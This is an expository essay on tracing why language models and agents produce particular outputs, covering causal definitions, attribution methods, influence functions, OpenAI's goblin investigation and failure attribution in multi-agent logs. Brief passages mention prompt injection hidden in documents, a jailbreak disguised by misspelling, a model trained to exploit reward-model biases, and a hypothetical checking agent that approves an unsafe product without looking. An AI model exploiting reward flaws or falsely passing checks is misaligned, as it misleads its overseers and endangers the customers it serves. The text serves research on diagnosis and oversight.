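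| Shop's sentence | Parent's sentence | Answers with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 98% |
| Absent | Present | 97% |
| Present | Absent | 96% |
| Absent | Absent | 10% |

Removing either sentence alone makes almost no difference, so by Cleve and Zeller's definition neither caused the warning. But removing both makes the warning rare, because each sentence can produce it without the other.

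In 2005 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause, meaning the cause of a particular event, that deals with such cases. To apply it, we can simplify the table to a rule. Let A and B be 1 if the shop's and the parent's sentences are present and 0 if they are absent, and let W be 1 if the warning appears:

W = max(A, B)

In the actual case, A and B are both 1. Changing A to 0 leaves W at 1, because B is still 1. Halpern and Pearl let us test A while setting B to a value it didn't actually have. With B at 0, W is 1 when A is 1 and 0 when A is 0, so the shop's sentence is a cause of the warning. By the same reasoning, so is the parent's. Halpern and Pearl also require, roughly, that the outcome still occur when we change the other factors but keep the suspected cause. An instruction to keep answers short isn't a cause, because it makes no difference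 to W whatever A and B are.

Halpern proposed a simpler version in 2015, in which we can hold other factors only at their actual values. The cause is then the pair of sentences, and each sentence is only part of it. This is probably more useful to an engineer, who would have to remove both sentences to stop the warning.

Delta debugging looks for a small prompt that still produces the warning, so it keeps only one of the two sentences and doesn't identify the pair. If the engineer then deletes that sentence from the full prompt, the warning will still appear because the other sentence is still there.

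Redundant causes also occur in ordinary programs, but they are probably more common in prompts, because developers often repeat an instruction to make sure that a model follows it, and posttraining may already favour the same behaviour. Halpern and Pearl's definition also assumes that we know the rule connecting causes to outcomes, whereas the engineer has to discover it by experiment. The sentences in a 20-sentence prompt have more than a million possible combinations, and testing each one takes many answers from the model.

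### Ordinary software can be hard to trace too

Root causes can also be hard to find in conventional programs larger than the factorial example. Cleve and Zeller cite early studies in which finding the root cause took up 95% of debugging effort. In one of their own cases, a new version of a widely used debugging tool differed from the old one by 178,000 lines, which they divided into 8,721 separate changes. Most combinations of these changes gave no clear test result, but their software still found the one change responsible in 470 tests. Grouping changes to the same function together reduced that to 97 tests, which took about four hours.

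Conventional faults can be especially hard to find when they affect a language model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs outside the model's weights that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year.

The first bug began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much more common, reaching 16% in the worst hour. The second came from a configuration error on 25 August that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so somebody who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the reply. The third sometimes made the software drop the most probable token.

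Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Suppose, for example, that 5% of answers are normally bad and that 20% are bad when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate of bad answers rises from 5% to 5.12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise with a standard statistical test, Anthropic would need to grade about half a million answers from before the change and as many from after it. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the rate rises to 7.4%, and about 1,600 answers from each period are enough.

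Anthropic's evaluations also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause.

The third bug was the hardest to trace. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The compiler mishandled a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after that method, and even on whether the engineers had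 turned on their debugging tools.

The new failures wouldn't have occurred if the engineers had kept the workaround or if the compiler had worked correctly, so the compiler bug and the removal of the workaround both count as causes. The compiler bug is the better candidate for the root cause because it came first and because fixing it removes the need for a workaround.

The objection is therefore partly right. Unreliable replay and faults that disappear under observation are old problems, and with enough runs an engineer can often overcome them. But Anthropic's engineers had advantages they wouldn't have had with the pool-chlorine line. A method for finding the most probable tokens either returns them or doesn't, so the engineers could say exactly what had gone wrong. They reproduced the fault in a short piece of code, which gave the right result on an ordinary processor. They could also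 restore the earlier version of the software without changing anything Claude had learned.

### Which faults remain traceable

Many failures in applications that use language models are of this ordinary kind. *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (2024) examined 100 open-source projects and found 546 defects in how they used language models. The defects fell into 18 common patterns, and simple code changes could fix many of them.

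Even these faults can be misleading, because the error often appears far from its source. *LIDL* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that searched the web when users asked "what can you do?" The cause was a missing prompt for describing the assistant's abilities, and adding one fixed the problem, although the behaviour had pointed to the code that chose which part of the system should answer.

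Tan and colleagues' method, LIDL, maps the connections between an application's code, prompts and configuration files. It then has a language model judge whether correcting each suspected file would fix the failure. On 146 real defects, the best version put a correct file among its top three candidates 77% of the time, a correct function 69% and a correct line 50%. LIDL doesn't change or run the code to check these judgements, so an engineer still has to test the candidates. Tan and colleagues also left out defects without a clear location, and they defined the correct location as the lines that a repair had changed. Their results therefore apply to faults that somebody could locate and repair.

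*LLMRCA* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, looked at running applications instead of source code. The researchers introduced 42 faults into a question-answering system that looks up documents before it replies. They recorded each request's prompt, documents and settings, along with measurements such as processor use, and trained their software on 1,000 normal requests. When something went wrong, the software looked for the part of the system that differed most from normal. For faults that affected the quality of answers, its first guess was correct 91% of the time across 100 different questions.

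Changes to a prompt were easier to trace than some traditional faults. Among faults that affected the system's performance, the first suspect was correct for nearly all those involving prompts, documents or similar context, but for only 52% of those involving overloaded processors. This is probably because a changed prompt is visible in the records, whereas an overloaded processor slows many parts of the system at once. But ordinary monitoring can miss a bad prompt. In one test, the prompt asked for 300 words instead of two sentences, and the model followed it.

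But they created their "LLM fault" by replacing one model with another, which differs from a fault in what a model has learned. The researchers acknowledge that their software can't assess factual accuracy or errors in reasoning. It can find how a system differs from a version that worked, but there is no such version of a model that has always associated bleach with pool chlorine.

An engineer tracing the pool-chlorine line should still start by checking for ordinary causes, such as a recent change to the system prompt, a document about pool supplies or a fault on one group of servers. If the line keeps appearing after the engineer has ruled these out, the cause is more likely in the weights, and restoring last month's version of the shop's software won't remove it.

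## Tracing an output to prompt words, network parts and training data

An engineer who has ruled out a recent change to the shop's software can use attribution methods to try to trace the pool-chlorine line to the prompt, the network or the training data. Tracing it to the prompt usually requires access to the model's probabilities. Tracing it to parts of the network requires the weights, and tracing it to training documents requires the training data, which most companies keep private.

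### Words in the prompt

The simplest approach is to remove a sentence from the prompt and see whether the line becomes less probable. A model assigns a probability to any text, so the engineer can give it the shortened prompt and the original answer up to the line, and read off the probability that the line comes next. This takes one calculation, whereas delta debugging requires sampling hundreds of new answers and checking them for the line.

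Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed this idea into a general method. ContextCite treats each sentence of the context, such as a document the assistant has looked up, as a possible source. It creates random shortened versions of the context, each of which keeps about half the sentences, and calculates the probability p of the original statement for each version. It then fits a simple model to the results:

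log [p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if a version keeps sentence i and 0 if it doesn't, d is the number of sentences, and the weight wᵢ is sentence i's attribution score. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which ContextCite uses because effects are often additive on this scale. The table gives invented figures for the words "pool chlorine" in the assistant's answer.

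| Document on pool supplies | Instruction to warn about mixtures | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38% | −0.5 |
| Absent | Present | 4.7% | −3.0 |
| Present | Absent | 18% | −1.5 |
| Absent | Absent | 1.8% | −4.0 |

Removing the document lowers the probability by 33 percentage points in one case and 16 in the other, but it lowers the log-odds by 2.5 both times. The document's score is therefore 2.5, and the instruction's is 1.0.

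A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so ContextCite uses a fitting method called LASSO, which sets most of the weights to zero. It therefore needs few calculations. In one example, 32 shortened versions of a 98-sentence context were enough. Removing many sentences at once also helps when two sentences are redundant causes, because some versions leave out both.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used question-answering and news-summary tasks to test whether the scores predicted the effect of further random removals. With 32 versions per example, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including removing one sentence at a time. When an attacker had hidden instructions in a document to change the model's answer, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

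ContextCite looks for sentences that led the model to make a statement, whether or not they support it. For example, if the model misread a document about pool covers as advice about chlorine, ContextCite should point to that document, while a search for supporting evidence might find nothing.

Running the model dozens of times for every statement is slow. A faster method, AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe, uses the attention weights that the network computes anyway. A network has many attention heads, each of which draws information from earlier tokens in its own way. Simply averaging their weights is unreliable, because some heads matter much more than others. AT2 learns a coefficient θₕ for each head h by removing text from a set of training examples, and then scores a sentence s in any new prompt as

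score(s) = Σ θₕ × attentionₕ(s)

It was about as accurate as methods that remove text from every new example, and several times more efficient. It can also attribute an answer to sentences in a model's chain of thought, which would help an engineer find which steps of the written reasoning affected the answer.

Attention-based methods also have an advantage in long conversations. In one collection that *Tokengeist* (2026) examined, half the conversations had at least 77 sentences, and ContextCite had to estimate each sentence's weight from 64 shortened versions of the conversation. Attention-based methods were better at finding the original source of a statement and needed only one pass through the network per call, instead of 64.

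### What the model already knows

A low score can mean that the sentence had nothing to do with the output, or that the model learned the same information in training and can produce the output without the sentence.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether attribution methods can tell these cases apart. They gave three open models extra training on cybersecurity documents. They built a test from 1,987 questions, each with three passages from those documents and three from documents left out of the extra training. Four attribution methods, including ContextCite, had to identify which passages contained information from the extra training. The best result was 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The extra training also changed which passages the methods ranked highest, even though the passages were the same.

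Nobody designed these methods for that task, so Trinh and colleagues had to add rules that turned scores into guesses. Better rules probably wouldn't have helped much, because in the two smaller models the scores for the two kinds of passage overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) found a similar weakness when it tested whether such methods could distinguish claims based on supplied documents from claims based on the model's memory. It measured how often a method ranked a random claim of one kind above a random claim of the other, so 0.5 is chance. ContextCite scored 0.507 on one Qwen model. Removing the whole context at once scored between 0.62 and 0.75 across six models, which is still too low to rely on for any single claim.

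The engineer can remove everything from the prompt except the customer's question. If the line is just as probable as before, the weights can produce it without the rest of the prompt. But the document on pool supplies may still have contributed to the line when it was in the prompt.

### Parts of the network

To find which parts of the network produced an output, researchers can change its internal state instead of its prompt. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, and copy the numbers that one component computed in the first run into the second. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give the example of "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". A model should continue the first with a singular verb and the second with a plural one, so a suitable measure is

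M = P(singular verb) − P(plural verb)

Suppose M is 0.8 for "The book" and −0.6 for "The books", a difference of 1.4. Researchers run the model on "The book" again but hold one component at the values it had for "The books". If M falls from 0.8 to 0.1, that component accounts for half of the difference. If M stays at 0.8, either the component doesn't matter here or other components can compensate for the change.

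By repeating this for every connection between components, researchers can look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces the behaviour. They test a circuit by letting it respond to the change of prompt while everything outside it stays frozen:

faithfulness = change in M with only the circuit responding / change in M with the whole network responding

A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full change. Testing each connection separately takes too long in a large network, so newer methods use gradients to estimate all the effects together, which is somewhat less precise.

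The circuit can depend on the prompt's wording. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 1,000 prompts that tested the same grammar rule in different sentence patterns, and identified a circuit for each prompt. The circuits fell into two groups that had almost no connections in common. Circuits also varied with wording on two other tasks and in a second small model. Wu and colleagues argue that finding one circuit for a whole task may be infeasible, because nobody can test every way of wording it. Larger models may behave differently, but an engineer who finds the circuit behind one pool-chlorine line shouldn't assume that the same circuit produced the next one.

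### Attribution graphs

Activation patching shows that a component matters but not what it represents, and many components do several unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's way around this problem, which is to train a second network to imitate the parts of the model that process each token between attention steps. The second network uses features, few of which are active on any one text. Many of them correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Anthropic used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

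To study one prompt, the researchers put these features in place of the parts they imitate, add an error term wherever the imitation is inaccurate, and keep the model's attention weights fixed. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the result behaves identically to the original model, but only on that prompt. Its features also affect each other in a simple way. The contribution of feature s to a later feature t is

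A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where aₛ is how active s is and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection. The input to t is the sum of these contributions. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the contributions as lines between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines, so software keeps only the most influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and loses about 20% of the explanation. A researcher then labels the features and groups similar ones together.

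Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Another path led directly from Dallas to Austin. To check the graph against the original model, they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Using the same method, they found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths.

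Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They admit that this rate is hard to quantify, and they relied on their own judgement of what counted as satisfying. Even in the successful cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the failures occur because the version with features imitates the original model imperfectly. In a small test model, it chose the same next token as the original for only 50% of prompts when it ran without error terms, although the test excluded easy predictions. Error terms correct for these differences, but nobody can interpret them. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling, the graph showed almost nothing but error terms for the words of the request.

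Other failures occur because the method keeps attention fixed. When Claude correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)" but didn't show how Claude had recognised that 1945 was the right year. A later extension partly fills this gap by also tracing why attention moved information between particular tokens.

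Ameisen and colleagues also suppressed individual features in the original model to test whether the graphs predicted the effects on other features. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But when they made the same change in the original model and in the version with features, the results diverged more with every layer, so a graph is less reliable for long chains of causes than for single steps.

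A graph can separate several causes of the same answer. In one case, Anthropic had trained a model to exploit biases in the software that scored its answers, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model said "Chocolate". Features that represented the biases contributed to this answer, but general recipe features contributed more. Training seemed to have taught the model to mention chocolate in any recipe, whether or not it was representing the scorer's preferences. Pushing the bias features to negative values still changed the answer to "vegetables". This shows that the features could influence the answer, but not that the answer depended on them, because pushing them negative is a bigger change than removing them.

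Research in 2026 has made attribution graphs easier to use, but many of their limits remain. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group features, although it covers only one model and a limited set of tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that a circuit may cover only part of the real mechanism because the features only approximate the model's calculation.

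Stricter tests can help researchers avoid overinterpreting a graph. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen set two conditions for planning in a study of how models plan rhymes. The network has to represent the planned word before writing it, and that representation has to affect what it writes. A graph that appears to show planning could fail either condition.

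### Documents in the training data

Even a complete graph wouldn't explain why the network connects bleach with pool chlorine, because that connection comes from training. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how an output would change if one training document had counted for slightly more or less.

Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise the average loss over n documents. The loss on a document z, written L(z, θ), is low when the model predicts its text well. If z counts for slightly more in that average, by an amount ε, the best weights move by approximately

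Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists how quickly the loss on z changes with each weight, and the minus sign means that the weights move towards predicting z better. H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. Its inverse keeps the movement small in directions that would badly damage predictions of the other documents. Multiplying by the gradient of the output's log-probability gives the influence of z on an output y to a prompt x:

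influence = −∇log P(y | x, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = −1/n.

A model with a single weight shows how the formula works. Suppose raising the weight by one unit would raise the log-probability of the pool-chlorine line by 0.3 and lower the loss on a leaflet about pools by 0.4, and that H is 0.5. The influence of the leaflet is then −0.3 × (1/0.5) × (−0.4), or 0.24. If the leaflet is one of a million documents, removing it would lower the log-probability by only 0.24 millionths, so it would take a great many similar documents to make a noticeable difference.

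For a large network the formula is only an approximation. A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to simplify it, for example by treating each layer separately. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but companies usually stop training large models before that point, and posttraining then changes the weights again with different goals. The estimate also assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change in the training data, which is reasonable for removing one leaflet but not for removing everything ever written about pool safety.

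In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. In the larger models, the most influential documents were more likely to share ideas with the output, not just words. The best check on such a result is to retrain the model without those documents, but this is practical only for small models. Zhe Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests on language models, partly because of the approximations they rely on. A high influence score is a reason for an engineer to read a document, but not proof that the document caused the output.

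### Matching the exact words

Searching the training data for the output's exact words is much easier. OLMoTrace does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. According to *OLMoTrace* (2025), the tool searches trillions of tokens in an average of 4.5 seconds per answer, for answers averaging about 450 tokens.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a version of the method called SimpleTrace. For each token in the answer, the software finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs word for word in the training data. It estimates each passage's rarity by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, then keeps only the rarest passages (23 for a 450-token answer). This removes common phrases that would match many documents by chance. The software then retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining passage.

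A match shows where the wording occurs, but not why the model wrote it. A sentence about pool chlorine might appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have written it even if any one of them had been missing from the training data. A model can also learn an association from documents that express it in different words, which an exact search won't find.

Even small changes of wording can make the source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming variables and other items. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 it was much worse than another method at ranking the true source first. Each new name interrupted the match and left only short pieces that many documents share.

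Copied wording may also have little to do with the part of an answer that matters. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's moral judgements, 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Decisions are probably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference. But finding the source of a phrase in the reasoning doesn't explain why the model reached one verdict rather than another.

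### How OpenAI traced the goblins

A company with its own training records can sometimes trace a model's habit using little more than word counts. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked it to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using the creatures in metaphors, and the company wasn't especially worried.

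Mentions of goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed where they came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one called Nerdy had a system prompt telling the model to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that if the model had just picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

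The system prompt explained part of the pattern, but mentions of goblins seemed to increase with each new model, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures.

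This didn't explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when that prompt was used. The company therefore tracked mentions in answers with and without the prompt during training, and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion in both.

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then made the habit stronger. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples in later training, which taught the model the habit again. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The investigation also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

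OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. As a temporary fix, OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention these creatures or other animals unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

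The evidence that the reward encouraged goblins is good, because it compares answers to the same task, which rules out goblins suiting some tasks better than others. But answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. OpenAI could test this by changing only the word "goblin" to a duller one and scoring the answers again.

The evidence about how the habit spread is weaker. Mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt could have risen together because something else increased both, and OpenAI says only that its evidence "suggests" that the habit transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. The clearest test would be to repeat the training without the reward, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so. The feedback loop explains how mentions of goblins multiplied, but not why the first ones appeared.

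### Why this trace worked

The goblin mentions were easier to trace than the pool-chlorine line because software can count a word in millions of answers without anyone judging their quality. The mentions were also concentrated among users with the Nerdy personality setting, so OpenAI knew where to look. Most importantly, the company had the answers from training and could see how the reward had scored them. An outside researcher might have noticed the link to the setting but couldn't have found the reward. The shop's engineer has the same problem if another company trained the model.

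OpenAI explained why goblins became common in its models' answers, but not why any one answer mentioned them. After a 175% rise, about 64% of the mentions are extra. As with the advice about fresh air, nobody can tell from one answer whether its mention is one of the extra ones, since the user may have been writing a fantasy novel. To explain a single mention, OpenAI would have to study that prompt and how the network processed it. An attribution graph might then show which features led to the word, but not that a reward had strengthened those features.

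### Whether the goblins had a purpose

OpenAI designed the reward to encourage playfulness, and nobody intended it to produce goblins. On a theory like Millikan's, the goblins could still have a function if training favoured them for something they did. Whether training did so depends on which features of the output raised the reward.

The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the distinction with a toy that sorts balls by letting smaller ones fall through holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. If the reward favoured goblins because they made answers more playful, then a goblin in a Nerdy answer has the function of making it playful. But if goblins only happened to appear in answers that were playful for other reasons, they have no function, just as the balls' colour plays no part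 in the sorting. Replacing the word and scoring the answers again would therefore help answer both the philosophical question and the technical one.

A user who chose the Nerdy personality wanted a playful assistant, so a goblin might serve both her purpose and OpenAI's. It is harder to find a function for the goblins in other answers, because the reward never applied to those answers. If OpenAI is right about how the habit spread, these goblins began as a side effect of training the same network for a different style. If a parent who never chose the Nerdy personality asks about bleach and reads about a "little goblin of a gas", the reward may help explain the word, even though the word serves neither the parent's purpose nor OpenAI's.

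## Finding the decisive step and the motive in an agent's record

So far the shop's assistant has written one answer at a time. Suppose the shop now lets it search for products, read safety data sheets and place orders, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. A model that works this way is called an agent. Several agents with different instructions can work on the same job.

An agent leaves more evidence than a chatbot because software can record every step. Huo and colleagues call this record a trajectory. Each entry contains the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took and what it observed afterwards. If a customer's basket contains the wrong cleaner, an engineer can search the trajectory for the step that put it there.

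Each step an agent takes builds on the ones before it, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can misunderstand an instruction in its first step and show no sign of trouble until much later. Agents that fix software problems often take more than 40 steps, so there are many steps to check for the original mistake.

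### What makes a step decisive

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run, but researchers define the responsible step differently. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest step that introduced the error behind the failure. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable.

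These definitions can give three different answers about the same run. Suppose a customer has just used bleach in her bathroom and asks what else she can safely clean it with. Three agents handle her request:

1. The research agent misreads a data sheet and reports that a glass cleaner contains no ammonia.
2. The sales agent recommends the glass cleaner and repeats the claim. Its instructions favour the week's special offer, which happens to be this cleaner, so it would have recommended it even if the report had been right.
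3. The checking agent has a list of products that contain ammonia and is supposed to compare every recommendation with it. It approves this one without looking.

| Definition | Decisive step | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The error entered the run here | 1 | The false claim about ammonia began with the research agent |
| Correcting this step would have led to success | 2 | A correct report would have changed nothing, but a different recommendation would have been safe |
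| Failure became inevitable here | 3 | Until then, the checking agent could still have stopped the recommendation |

The definition based on correction also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

where τ is the original run, τ′ is the run with that mistake corrected, and Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. They keep the steps before the correction as they were and adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness". If this means that every later agent also does its job properly, correcting the research agent's report is enough, and the decisive step moves from 2 to 1. Even a harmless early mistake could then count as decisive, because correcting it would remove all the later mistakes too.

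*RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rerunning the system from the corrected step, so that later agents can make their own mistakes. But agents sample their text, so the same correction might lead to success in six reruns out of ten, and someone still has to decide how often a correction must work before the step it fixes counts as decisive.

Inevitability has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues formally count failure as inevitable only when every feasible continuation fails. A model that samples could write almost anything next, so failure is hardly ever inevitable before the last step if the definition is read literally. They deal with this by considering each agent's role. If one agent makes up a fact and another agent is supposed to catch such errors but misses it, the decisive step is the missed check. This helps an engineer find which safeguard failed, but it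 could lead them to overlook the agent that made up the fact.

In the bathroom example, the shop should probably fix all three agents. But a benchmark needs one correct answer for each run, so how it defines that answer affects the scores.

### How well models find the step

Zhang and colleagues created the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems trying to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each run. The work took more than 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. When several agents made mistakes, the experts had to judge which mistake was the most serious. They did this mainly by reading the logs, although the definition calls for an experiment.

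In 2025, the best automated method named the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%. Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for two parts of the benchmark. On runs averaging 9 steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step 52% of the time. On runs averaging 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 was best, at 39%. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time on a 9-step run and 3% on a 29-step run.

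These percentages come from very few runs. The exact figures fit 33 correct answers out of 63 shorter runs and 11 out of 28 longer ones, and those totals would be about half of the runs in each part of the benchmark. The 95% confidence intervals are about 40% to 64% for the shorter runs and 24% to 58% for the longer ones. Each winner was also only one run ahead of second place, so we can't tell from these results which of the leading models is best.

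Zheng and colleagues argue that performance doesn't consistently improve with a model's size or ability, which is true among the seven small open models they tested. But more capable models do seem to have an advantage, since the weakest commercial model named the right step in 27 of the 63 shorter runs, while the best small model named it in no more than 15 with any of three prompting methods.

How a model reads the log also affects how well it finds the decisive step. When Deng and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 each whole log at once, it named the right step in 17.9% of 184 runs. Their method, DeFA, has the model first map which steps used information from earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. This raised the figure to 52.7%. The model came within three steps of the right one in 68.5% of runs when it read the whole log at once and in 71.7%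 with DeFA, so DeFA mainly helped it pinpoint the exact step.

One of their examples shows why it is difficult to pinpoint the decisive step. At step 12, an agent retrieved a table ranking films by their earnings. At step 16, another agent compared it with a second ranking but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the system answered that the rankings shared five films instead of six. The decisive error was at step 16, although it only became visible at step 19. The table from step 12 could be mistaken for the source, but it was correct.

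Later steps can also look worse than the mistake that caused them. In a run that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe, an agent clicked on the wrong link at step 12 and then spent many steps trying to recover. A method that scores each step separately may choose one of the failed recovery attempts. Their own method therefore adds some of the suspicion about later steps to the earlier steps they depend on:

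new score = own score + γ × average score of later steps that depend on it

The average gives more weight to later steps that attend more to the earlier one. Suppose the wrong click scores 3, a single failed retry scores 5, and γ is 0.5. The click's new score is 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5, while the retry stays at 5 because nothing comes after it. With a 9-billion-parameter model, this method found the decisive step in 47.6% of the shorter runs and 34.5% of the longer ones, compared with 39.7% and 21.8% for the best alternative using the same model.

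Some of the remaining errors may come from problems with the labels. In a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, researchers inserted the mistakes themselves, so they knew where each one was. GLM-5.2 identified the right step in 69.7% of text runs just by reading the whole log, almost four times its score on the original benchmark. Inserted mistakes may also be easier to notice than natural ones, so better labels probably don't explain the whole difference.

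### Signals the models don't report

Zheng and colleagues also looked for signs of the decisive step in the hidden states of small open models. They had each model read the log of a failed run, recorded its hidden state at the end of every step, and trained a linear probe to separate the decisive steps from the others. On a new run, the probe chose the step with the highest score. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the probe identified the decisive step in 48% of the shorter runs and 29% of the longer ones, compared with 14% and 7% for the model's own best answers.

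They describe this as a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, but the model may not know which step was decisive. The probe was trained on labeled runs, whereas the model had to answer without such training. The probe might therefore have learned what decisive steps in this benchmark usually look like, without detecting any mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that failures in Magentic-One, the system behind the longer runs, mostly began in the early steps, so a probe could do fairly well by preferring early planning steps. Training another probe on only the step number and the agent's name would show how well such patterns alone predict the decisive step.

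Zheng and colleagues also trained separate probes at two places in every layer. If the reported score comes from whichever probe did best on the test runs, some of its advantage is luck.

Jin and colleagues found that hidden states separate decisive steps from others only weakly, but they measured the overall similarity between hidden states in the last layer. Two states can be similar overall and still differ in the one direction that a trained probe uses, so this finding doesn't contradict the probe results.

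A second experiment gives better evidence that the information could affect a model's answers. Zheng and colleagues identified attention heads that tended to focus on the decisive step, and strengthened their influence on the step number the model wrote. This raised Qwen's accuracy on the shorter runs from 14% to 30%. But they used labelled runs to choose the heads, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have found the step without help.

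### Why the inputs matter

Who&When's logs mostly record what the agents wrote and leave out some of what they received. In the bathroom example, such a log would show the sales agent's recommendation but not the instruction it was given to favour the special offer. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When's runs, developers can't reliably find the decisive step from these logs.

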